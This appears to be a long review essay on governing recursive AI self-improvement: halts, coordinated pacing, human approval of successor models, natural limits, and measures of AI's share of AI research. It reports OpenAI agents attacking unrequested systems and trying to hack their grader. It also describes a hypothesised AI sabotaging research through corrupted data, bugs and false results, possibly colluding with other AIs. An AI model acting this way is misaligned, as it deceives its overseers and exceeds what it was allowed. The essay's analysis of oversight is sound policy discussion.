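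Conitzer allows one possible exception, in which the AI keeps consulting people after the handover by simulating them faithfully. Nobody can do that now, and an imperfect simulation would rely on the AI's learned model of human beings. A system that people had tried to align would already contain such a model, so consulting it would add no independent check.

The argument is convincing against a complete handover, but less so against a gradual one. A developer could use a modest, fairly well-understood AI to help check a slightly better one, with people examining the results each time. This involves no contradiction, and each step might be manageable. Conitzer replies that people may not be able to stay involved if the process moves too fast or the judgments become too complex. He adds that leading models have shown several kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and he is not sure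 anyone clearly foresaw them. Researchers can partly test how long people could keep up, and the answer would matter more than the logical point. For now, Conitzer regards reliance on automated alignment as a desperate last resort, better than nothing if companies are going to start RSI anyway. His impression is that even its most enthusiastic supporters do not feel ready.

### What a halt would cost

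One objection to a halt is that it gives up medical and scientific progress. Anthropic expects that AI able to build itself could do enormous good in science and healthcare, but also warns of a greater risk of losing control. OpenAI treats recursive self-improvement as a goal, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*, and predicted in June 2026 that it would arrive by March 2028.

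Aguirre replies that people can build controllable AI tools that cure diseases and advance science without RSI. He made a similar distinction in 2025, when he said in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that many people want powerful tools for science and medicine, but not a race towards smarter-than-human AI designed to replace them. This answers part of the objection, because hospitals and laboratories could keep using the models they have during a halt to RSI. But the halt would still delay better tools if AI research now depends heavily on AI.

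The delay might harm medicine less than it first appears. Conitzer quotes Anthropic's own remark that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". A pause in producing ideas for new treatments does limited harm where trials are the holdup, but it could do a great deal of harm for diseases that nobody has a promising idea about.

Türk rejects the complaint about innovation more directly, arguing that nobody should have to give up human rights for technological progress, Global Issues reports. But the rights he says unchecked AI threatens include life and health, which a long delay to a cure would also affect. Anyone who appeals to rights still has to compare the danger of unchecked AI with the danger of delay.

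A halt could also obstruct safety research. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) warns against impeding breakthroughs that could help make AI safe, and against focusing so much on minor dangers that people overlook major ones. Obstructing safety research would be a particular problem for Türk's proposal, because he wants the limit to last until researchers have made RSI safe. They could do much of that work on existing models, but some faults may appear only when a system changes its own development over several rounds. A halt without an exemption for small, contained experiments might therefore stop researchers from gathering the evidence needed to end it.

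### Whether anyone could meet the conditions

A member of the FAR.AI group raised a second objection by leaving. If no reasonable list of conditions exists, a conditional halt is a permanent ban that sounds more moderate. A long list can have nearly the same effect even if each condition looks achievable, because, according to Conitzer's group, several conditions would probably have to hold at once. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of being met within ten years (an invented figure), the chance of meeting all of them in that time would be about 59% for five conditions and 12% for twenty.

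Supporters can fairly reply that failing to meet a condition is no reason to drop it. If engineers cannot show that a bridge will hold, the town should keep it closed until they can, however long that takes. This reply works only if the condition is necessary. Conitzer's three levels could help people judge that, because a better idea of what RSI would produce might let them strike out many conditions. A rule about space probes would be unnecessary, for example, if there were good reason to expect an AI that stayed within computer networks. Conitzer argues that people don't yet know how to think coherently about the conditions, but he does not call them impossible to meet.

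### What would count as showing safety

Even with a short list, somebody has to decide what counts as proof, and the proposals set different standards. Türk wants finished research, the civil society signatories want developers to show that they comply with safety requirements, and Aguirre wants a guarantee. A literal guarantee would mean no risk at all, a standard no aircraft or medicine could meet.

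A more realistic standard would set a maximum acceptable risk, but a good track record could hardly show that the standard had been met. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that the chance of losing control is below 1% for each new generation of AI. If every generation carried the same independent risk, a developer would need about 300 generations in a row without a failure, because $0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$. Nobody could run that test, because the generations would differ from one another and a single failure might be the catastrophe the test was meant to rule out. The comparison with medicines fails here because doctors can stop a drug trial that goes wrong, and the harm, though it may be severe, is limited to the participants.

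The evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as experiments on weaker systems or understanding a system well enough to predict what its successors will do. Conitzer holds that nobody can claim RSI is safe without understanding its risks. That is true, but for the same reason nobody can reliably estimate the danger. Ignorance supports a halt only for someone who already accepts that the developer bears the burden of proof. The possibility of an irreversible disaster is a good reason to accept this, though a weaker one for those who expect RSI to produce only a somewhat better version of today's AI.

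The civil society signatories offer the most workable approach, since an independent authority could set requirements and auditors could check whether a developer had met them. Meeting the requirements would show that a system was safe only if the authority had chosen them well, and it would have to choose them before anyone had seen self-improvement run. It could start with strict requirements and relax them as contained experiments produced results. The halt would be indefinite, not conditional, unless the authority announced in advance how much risk it would accept and which results would persuade it to lift the halt.

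## The case for slowing down together and keeping humans in the process

A conditional halt can leave developers waiting for proof that never comes. Many people inside the AI companies prefer a middle course that sets no final limit on self-improvement but lets developers slow it down together and has people approve each important step. Anthropic's chief executive holds a version of this view. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so, without halting model training or technical progress.

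### Three futures

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark make the fullest argument for a coordinated slowdown in *When AI builds itself*, their June 2026 essay for Anthropic. They describe three ways the next few years could go.

In the first future, progress stalls, perhaps because larger models stop bringing proportionate gains or chips and electricity run short. Society would then have the most time to adapt, though today's models would still change a great deal. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, one model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, and patching them fast enough became the difficulty. Favaro and Clark think this future is unlikely because no capability they can measure has levelled off yet.

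In the second future, AI does most AI development, while people still choose the research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more, and a government could use the same efficiency to watch its whole population. Favaro and Clark think the evidence points towards this future.

In the third, AI systems design and build their own successors. Computing power determines how fast this happens, and people mostly check what the systems do. The systems might solve the alignment problem, or be wise enough to stop if they could not. But the rare misbehaviour of today's models might compound from one generation to the next until people lost control, and people might lack the tools to tell which was happening.

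Extra time is most useful in the second future, when people can still judge results and could build the tools they would need in the third. Amodei makes a similar point about timing. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of AI from the models of the day, just as they could learn little about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying. He cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the software that was grading them. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work, before models become critically capable, could greatly reduce the risk.

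This is a reasonable explanation of what a slowdown is for, but it could be used to put one off indefinitely. If stronger models are better subjects for safety research, next year's will be better still. Amodei also needs to claim that researchers can already learn most of what they need to know from present models, and nobody can be sure of that.

### What a credible pause would need

One company could pause immediately, but Favaro and Clark argue that this would achieve little, because it would change which company leads without starting the wider public discussion they think is missing. A lone pause could even make everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. A useful pause would need several well-funded developers, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. If that were possible, Favaro and Clark expect Anthropic would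 slow down or temporarily pause, provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

They add that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but they specify none of these themselves. Without an agreed trigger, every company can claim that it is too early to pause. Without a condition for lifting it, a pause may last forever or end as soon as somebody loses patience. And if nobody has the authority to decide whether either condition has been met, each party will interpret them in its own favour.

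### The request from inside the companies

The following month, employees of the leading companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development".

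The statement had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on 28 July (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). The number soon rose to 1,171, and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* later put it at more than 1,290. Many signatories are very senior, including Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, OpenAI's chief research officer and Google's vice-president for AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

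The signatories asked the government to help develop the tools but did not ask it to use them. They did not ask anyone to slow down now, and they named no level of capability, speed or date. News reports often missed this. For example, ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI.

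The request was so modest that both people who think a slowdown is urgent and people who doubt it will ever be necessary could sign, which probably helped to attract so many names. The signatures are good evidence that senior people in rival companies take the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence that they would accept any particular limit. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, explained that he signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Each company would then know that the others know it too, which matters if each is afraid of being the only one to slow down. He also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government became involved.

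### How much slowing is enough

In November Amodei suggested a rule that comes close to specifying all three of Favaro and Clark's conditions. He had come to believe that no company should attempt "full RSI", with no human intervention or understanding. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) therefore called for a legal speed limit. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using any significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would begin when the developer had the new model and end after the set period, though a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Someone would still have to decide what counts as "significantly" more capable.

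The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) welcomed the idea in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* but thought it far too weak. He estimated that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and he generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Two months is a small part of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

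Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Because the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei still considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. They differ mainly over how long alignment will take. Nobody knows, so the agency's power to extend the wait may matter more than the number of days in the original rule.

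Boaz Barak of OpenAI faces the same difficulty. He wants people to keep control by using well-behaved AI to monitor and contain the rest. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Being Against Handoverism* that even this plan requires a limit on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or implement one.

### Governing self-improvement while it runs

Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, start from the assumption that self-improvement may go ahead without a pause. A moratorium would work only if every leading developer in every major country agreed to it and others could verify their compliance, and the three writers see no such agreement in sight. They also think existing forms of regulation would fail. The rules for nuclear power, aviation and finance depend on people being able to understand the work and keep up with it, and on somebody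 being accountable for it. All three conditions may fail when AI does the research.

Their proposal gives people authority at the points where a mistake would be hardest to undo. Before an AI system began a research project, human researchers would sort its expected actions by risk. Routine work could go ahead at full speed. People would have to read and approve a written case for anything harder to reverse, such as a change to the training process for the next model or to the tests used to evaluate it. Nobody could create or deploy a successor model without human approval.

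An independent panel outside the company would review what happened. If a safeguard froze the work, only a panel member could release it, so a manager with a deadline could not restart the system. The panel would report to a new government body and could do so without going through the company's board. Ginns and colleagues tested the structure on paper against five hypothetical incidents, each modelled on behaviour seen in real experiments, and found that it would stop three of them before they took effect. That is a fairly modest result, given that the designers set the test themselves.

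Requiring approval of every successor would also create a point in each generation at which someone must decide whether to proceed. Conitzer observes that there may be no single moment when anyone decides to begin RSI unless people create one by drawing a clear red line.

It would also slow the process without anyone having to measure capability. The reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Favaro and Clark apply to organisations. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

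$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

If AI does 90% of the work 50 times faster than before and people do the remaining 10% at their usual speed, the whole process runs about 8.5 times faster. However fast the AI becomes, the process can never run more than 10 times faster. Because human work sets this limit, a company in a hurry will want to shorten human approval first. At Anthropic, AI already writes code faster than people can comfortably review it, and an automated reviewer now also reads every proposed change.

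The proposal still has part of the problem that its designers see in a moratorium, because a country that adopted it alone would slow its own developers while foreign ones carried on. Letting routine work run at full speed reduces that disadvantage, so governments might accept this system more readily than a halt. But the most important steps would still take longer than for a rival without such rules.

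### Promises that wait for other people

Critics of the race doubt that conditional promises will bind anyone. In November 2026 Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accused Anthropic of warning the public about recursive self-improvement while boasting of it to prospective investors as a "competitive advantage". The institute also pointed out that Anthropic had that year abandoned an earlier promise to pause unsafe development.

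The form of the new promise gives them another reason for doubt. If five companies each promise to pause once the other four verifiably have, all five can keep racing forever without breaking their word. The promise also depends on verification methods that don't exist yet, so it doesn't currently require any company to pause.

Such a promise could still become useful if a government set up the checks and required everyone to stop on the same day. Five companies that had made such promises could hardly object to the principle. Anthropic has also accepted some disadvantage without waiting for its rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed training its next model to improve security and alignment. But a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes. The critics are right that such a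 promise needs a law behind it, and Amodei now wants legislation too, though milder than what the institute wants.

### Commercial motives

Other sceptics doubt the warnings themselves. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that Favaro and Clark's essay appeared days after Anthropic, valued at nearly $1 trillion, confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down". He saw little in the company's evidence to worry about and thought a slowdown had no chance of happening, since Elon Musk, for one, would never agree to it. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, complained that the big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train".

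Tegmark and Giansiracusa both accuse Anthropic of insincerity, Tegmark because he thinks the danger is real and the company is making it worse, and Giansiracusa because he doubts there is much danger. Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, seems about right that the essay contains "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs".

Conitzer wonders whether any company would market a product by describing the damage it could do. This only partly answers the suspicion that the warnings are self-serving, because a warning that a product is dangerous also advertises its power, and a company that is ahead may gain from a rule that stops others from catching up. The signatures from people at several competing companies are better evidence of sincerity, since their employers cannot all gain from keeping the same company ahead. However, many of the signatories presumably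 own shares in AI companies.

Some evidence does not require trusting the companies. As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could. After this single general instruction, it built a small one from scratch, and when he asked for improvements, it tried several, apparently with some success. The experiment shows that AI can carry out many of the steps in building a model without help, but the result was far weaker than the system that made it, so whether AI could build something better than itself remains open.

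### Approval without understanding

The most serious objection to relying on a human signature is that people may go on approving successors they no longer understand, as Conitzer's comparison with bail judges suggests. Ordinary engineering already shows early signs of this. Favaro and Clark quote an Anthropic employee who said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore".

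A simple calculation shows what is lost. Let $d$ be the share of proposed successors that are dangerous, $c$ the share of the dangerous ones that reviewers refuse, and $f$ the share of the safe ones that they refuse by mistake. The probability that an approved successor is dangerous is then

$$\frac{d(1-c)}{d(1-c)+(1-d)(1-f)}.$$

As an invented example, suppose 5% of proposed successors are dangerous. Reviewers who understand the work might refuse 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones, so about 1.2% of the successors they approve would be dangerous. Reviewers who cannot follow the work refuse safe and dangerous successors equally often, so $c=f$ and the share stays at 5%. Over ten approved successors, the chance of letting at least one dangerous one through is about 11% in the first case and 40% in the second. Being stricter would not help the second group, because even if they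 refused half of all successors, 5% of those they approved would still be dangerous.

People already supervise experts they do not fully understand, but this may not extend to supervising a much more capable AI. A hospital board can oversee surgeons without being able to operate, because it can look at death rates and ask other surgeons. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern are roughly comparable in their ability to think. Existing expert bodies stretch this assumption, but the gap between them and the public is limited, while the gap between people and a much more capable AI might not be.

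A company or regulator could test whether its reviewers still understand what they sign by slipping known faults into the proposals they read and counting how many they catch. Airports test their security staff in a similar way, by sending fake weapons through the scanners. A falling score would show that approval was becoming a formality, and could trigger a slowdown. But the test works only for faults that people know how to make, and a superhuman system might make others.

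The remaining reply is to make refusal the default, so that reviewers reject any successor whose design nobody can explain to them. Approval would then remain meaningful, but the rule would in effect cap self-improvement at the level people could understand. The cap would rise only as people, perhaps with help from AI, got better at understanding the designs they were asked to approve.

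## The case that self-improvement will limit itself

Human approval slows self-improvement only where somebody insists on it, but several writers expect the process to slow down even without it. Some point to work that AI cannot speed up or discoveries that get harder to make, and two argue that an AI system would have its own reasons not to build a better one. If any of them is right, a cap may be unnecessary. Others expect AI to keep improving quickly but think society should put more of its effort into withstanding the effects.

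### Work that AI does not speed up

The simplest reason to expect a slowdown is Amdahl's law, which implies that the work left to people limits the speed of the whole process. Suppose AI takes on work that used to fill 80% of the time and does it ten times faster. That work now takes 8% of the original time and the rest still takes 20%, so the whole process takes 28% as long and runs about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the remaining 20% would limit the speedup to five times.

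The share of a company's code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much working time it takes over. Anthropic put the AI-written share of its code above 80% in May 2026, but writing code is only one part of building a model. If writing code took 30% of a team's time (an invented figure) and AI wrote 80% of the code, AI would take over only 24% of the team's time. Even if AI wrote its share instantly, the whole process would run only about 1.3 times faster. Some AI-written code doesn't replace human work at all. Anthropic's staff use Claude for exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs that nobody would otherwise have done, which raises AI's share of the code without saving any time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that researchers have to measure overall progress and cannot infer it from the speed of single tasks.

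The ceiling rises, however, as AI takes over more of the time.

| Share of time automated | Speed-up if AI does that share 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI does that share 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Each time the remaining human share halves, the ceiling doubles. Favaro and Clark, in their essay for Anthropic, suspect this share will keep shrinking. People are still better at choosing problems and knowing which results to trust, but models may eventually acquire this skill too, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny. Favaro and Clark also think most progress needs little inspiration. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart, and in between researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix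 it.

Some work may take longer to automate. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that new insights have to come one after another, so running more AI agents in parallel doesn't produce them any sooner. But an AI that thought a hundred times faster than a person could still do a year of such work in a few days. Physical work is a greater obstacle. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that there is a limit to how much anyone can speed up the manufacture of better chips, and that this will slow self-improvement.

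Even where these obstacles hold, Amdahl's law limits how fast AI improves, not how far. A process that runs 3.6 times faster makes ten years of progress in less than three years.

### Harder discoveries

Diminishing returns could slow self-improvement even if AI did all the research, and might prevent I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when progress would keep accelerating without more people or computing power, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration.

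Their model follows a gain around a loop. More capable AI adds to the research effort, more research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms give more capable AI for the same computing power. Let $r$ be the response of algorithmic efficiency to research effort, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Let $e$ be the response of research effort to capability, and $c$ the response of capability to efficiency. Acceleration sustains itself if

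$$r \cdot e \cdot c > 1.$$

If the product is below 1, gains shrink as they go round, and progress slows unless somebody adds people or computers.

Cunningham and colleagues put $r$ at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and this gives a $c$ of about 6.5. So $e$ must exceed about 0.15, meaning that each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Their best estimate of the actual figure comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, so this works out to about 9% a point.

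By these figures, the loop was too weak to sustain itself. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, so the loop was probably even weaker. But 9% is an average over a period when the return was rising, so the latest points may have been worth much more than the first. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

They also think that AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others, causing temporary "growth spurts". Suppose training needs two procedures that each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. Training still needs 50.5% of the original computing power, so overall efficiency does not quite double. The spurt ends unless AI can also improve the other procedure. Some procedures have little room for improvement, since one that is already 50% efficient can at most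 double its efficiency.

Checking whether a new version is better also gets harder as the gains get smaller. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, gives the example of a chess program that should play 1% better than its predecessor. Confirming this takes more than 10,000 games. A result of 5,050 wins to 4,950 would be weak evidence, because if the two programs were equally good and never drew, the new one would still lead by at least that much about one time in six. Halving the improvement roughly quadruples the number of games needed. An AI that has surpassed people is also hard to test because nobody knows how difficult its new tasks are. *From AGI to ASI* lists the shortage of good enough feedback and evaluation as one reason self-improvement might fizzle out, but also says the dynamics are poorly understood.

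### The bootstrap fallacy

By the 2000s, long before these models, many AI researchers had come to think it was a mistake to believe that a machine could improve itself without limit. They called this mistake the bootstrap fallacy. Hall (2007) examined the arguments on both sides in *Self-improving AI*.

The main argument for calling AI self-improvement a fallacy was based on experience. Researchers had spent decades building programs meant to learn and improve, and every one had stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. Two discovery programs by Douglas Lenat, AM and Eurisko, came closest to the kind of learning people wanted, but they too stalled. Nature seemed to offer no better examples. Chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build an artificial chimpanzee, and people do not become ever more intelligent by studying.

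A more theoretical argument concerns inductive bias, the assumptions that any learner needs to generalise from what it has seen. Strong assumptions make learning faster but suit fewer problems, and they can leave the learner stuck with a fairly good answer when a better one exists. A learner quick enough to be useful may therefore be too narrow to keep improving forever.

Evolution is a counterexample to the argument from experience. It also finds improvements and builds on them, so by the same reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled life. Hall found the example of the scientific community most persuasive. Individual scientists have limited memories, grow old and get set in their ways, but science as a whole has no obvious limit on what it can learn, because somebody with different assumptions eventually finds what the others missed. If people can build one machine with human-level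 intelligence, they can build a community of them. Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible, but that it would need a community of machines at the level of research scientists and would therefore begin more slowly than many feared.

The argument from experience is less convincing now than when Hall made it. He expected early human-level AI to work as secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, because automatic programming was then among the least developed parts of the field. The argument about inductive bias is still fairly strong by comparison. A thousand copies of one model are not much like a thousand scientists if they all share the same assumptions, so a company might run enough copies to match the size of Hall's community but lack the variety that community depends on.

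### Why an AI might refuse to build its successor

These limits all concern what AI can do, but Salib argues in a paper that first appeared in May 2024 that many AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. People worry about highly capable AI because nobody knows how to give it the right goals, and almost any goal would give it a reason to gather power and resources. An AI considering whether to build a more capable successor would face the same problem.

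If developers reward an AI for making paper clips, it may learn to value bending metal into the right shape, because bending usually earns the reward. If it then trains a successor with the same reward, the successor may discover that casting is quicker and learn to value casting instead. The developers would get more paper clips, but the first AI would see the successor as a failure and a competitor for metal. Real AIs have learned unintended goals like this. One that developers had rewarded for opening chests learned to value the keys, and kept collecting them even when there were twice as many keys as chests.

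Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, to recognise the danger of doing so, and to align a successor with its own goals. Salib considers all six possible orders and thinks an AI would most likely recognise the danger first, because anything that understands AI well enough to improve it should also see that a better version might want something else. It would learn to align a successor last, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than a capable and aligned one. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

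This order is plausible for an AI whose abilities all rise together. Turchin warns that dangerous self-improvement could instead begin in a system that is very good at writing code but poor at most other things. Such a system might improve itself before it understood any reason not to.

The economist Joshua Gans had earlier reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). He imagines an economy in which the strong can take everything from the weak, and an AI that wants paper clips but starts with no power. He assumes that the AI can improve itself only by switching on specialist AIs, and that it can become powerful only by switching on a specialist in gaining power. That specialist would soon be stronger than the first AI and would use all the resources to gain more power. The first AI would end up with no paper clips, so it does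 better to leave the specialist off.

Gans's result is narrower than it first appears. His AI would switch on a research specialist because it could withhold resources from the specialist. It would go on improving its technology and refuse only improvements that threatened its resources, so people who want a cap on capability would still have reason to worry. The result also depends on the specialist being a separate system. Gans accepts that the danger returns if an AI can rewrite itself and keep its original goals.

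Neither argument requires an AI to value survival for its own sake. The AI in Salib's argument objects to a successor with different goals, whether or not the successor destroys it. If it were sure that the successor shared its goals, it might accept being replaced. But Salib's argument requires the AI to have goals of its own that it tries to protect. Salib says the argument doesn't cover tools without such goals that people use to improve AI. It also gives little reassurance about an AI whose main goal is to do what its developers ask, because building the successor they ask for would serve that goal.

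The argument is much weaker if developers order the improvement. Salib accepts that people could push AI to superhuman levels themselves, including by running millions of human-level systems together. An AI that objected would have to refuse or resist. He imagines it corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code and producing false results, perhaps working with other AIs. That might slow progress, but it would mean that developers had already lost control of their systems. If they noticed, they would probably retrain the AI or use a more obedient one. At present people decide whether to train the next model, so an AI's reluctance would matter only if it could overrule them.

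### What the "self" refers to

The word "self" in "self-improvement" may suggest more independence than these systems have. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) asks where that self begins and ends. An AI system improves using a signal that indicates which outputs are better, and each automatic signal stands in for a person's judgment on a particular task. How well the process works therefore depends on who or what supplies the signal, as well as on the model.

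Salvaggio attributes many recent gains to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a computer can check each answer. This works well for mathematics and code, but better scores there do not show that a model can decide which research questions deserve attention. He compares a closed loop to a microphone too near its loudspeaker, which turns any sound into a howl. Agents with the same training tend to converge on the same ideas, so the process needs new information and more variety from outside.

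Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan likewise see a "growing chasm" between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they report that expert reviewers firmly rejected papers by leading AI agents that had attempted open-ended AI research. Salvaggio writes that the agents handled the engineering but did not change course when an approach was clearly failing.

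This is a good objection to a sealed system that learns only from itself, but AI companies don't run sealed systems. Cursor's Composer learns from its users' reactions, and every training experiment gives new information about what works. Much AI research is also easy to check, because a computer can measure whether a new training method produces a better model for the same cost. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration in such tasks is more likely in the near term than a broad one, but they add that it could spread to other tasks, for example if AI found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

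### Slow institutions and resilience

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep growing quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI improves. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years.

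Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. In the newer essay, Kapoor and colleagues criticise both AI executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and industry critics who share that expectation and so concentrate on slowing AI down. They are equally critical of people who want to keep existing institutions as they are. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but would use it to reform institutions, for instance by finding faster ways to test drugs safely.

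They also want to make resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, central to managing AI's risks. Aligning AI is only one defence among many, and they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. This is a strong practical argument. Good backups make a hospital safer from an attack by any AI, including one whose developer ignored every limit, whereas a cap protects people only from AI whose developers obey it.

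However, slow institutions protect people from some dangers better than others. A new drug has to pass trials before it can help anyone, but an AI can break into computers without their owners' approval. The human bottleneck can also delay defence, as slow patching did in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Kapoor and colleagues could fairly reply that this is why resilience needs more attention, but it is also a reason for some restraint on AI while defenders catch up.

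### A ceiling may come too late

Every argument that self-improvement will slow down leaves open whether it will slow down soon enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points to an AI's capability and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total gain approaches 20 points but never reaches it. The AI would therefore never become dangerous if that took a gain of 25 points, but it would after two rounds if it took only 15. Those two rounds also bring three quarters of the total gain, and they come when people have had the least time to prepare.

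Turchin argues that AI could pass a dangerous level even if returns diminish everywhere. He counts about 30 places where an AI could improve, from its hardware to the way it learns. If each yielded only a 10% gain and the gains multiplied, the AI would become about 17 times better overall. He thinks this could produce a mild form of superintelligence without recursion. The gains may not multiply, however, since Amdahl's law describes a common case in which they do not.

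A short burst of progress could also do lasting harm. Cunningham and colleagues warn that it would leave less time to build safeguards and could turn a small lead between companies or countries into a very large one. That lead might persist after the burst ended.

Confidence in a natural limit is also a weak reason to oppose a cap. If self-improvement will stall below some dangerous level, a cap at that level would prevent little progress, because hardly anyone would reach it. Enforcing the cap would still cost money and require giving somebody the power to do so. A cap would prevent the most progress if the expected limits failed to appear, which is also when people would most need one.

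## How much of AI development AI already does

Whether AI self-improvement needs a cap depends on how far AI already improves AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) have published figures about their own work, and outsiders have checked some of them. The results look contradictory. Claude writes nearly all of Anthropic's code, but when researchers asked leading models to invent a better way of training AI, they achieved only a small fraction of what people had.

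### Code written and work led

Anthropic credited Claude with more than 80% of its code in May 2026, counting only lines that had gone into the company's main codebase and that it could trace to Claude. The rest included code generated by other software, so people typed less than a fifth. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which draws on a securities filing, puts the September share above 90%. Some of the rise may come from a change in what the company counted, because its leaders had already claimed 90% or more by June on a looser count that included scripts and experiments.

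The amount of code has grown much faster than Claude's share of it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer contributed 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. By the third quarter, according to the filing, it was over 45 times as much. Research is very unlikely to have also become five times faster between those quarters. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

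The volume of code may still be some evidence of how much research gets done. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, accepts that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. But in every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output. He had to assume that the new code was as good as the old and no wordier, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

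A better measure would show who directs the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates this using ratings by the company's own models. By this estimate, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But the raters come from the same family as the model they rate, and leading a project is harder to define than writing a line of code. Claude's share of the progress may also be much smaller than its share of the work if people still lead the few projects that matter most. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures.

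### Reaching a goal and choosing one

In one test that Anthropic has run on every new model, Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make the training run as fast as possible while the result still passes fixed checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

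The comparison between the two models is informative because they had the same task. The figure of 52 is much less informative, as Anthropic acknowledges, because it depends on how wasteful the starting code was. It does not imply that training a real frontier model would become 52 times faster. The human figure is what someone achieves in a working day, not the best a person could do.

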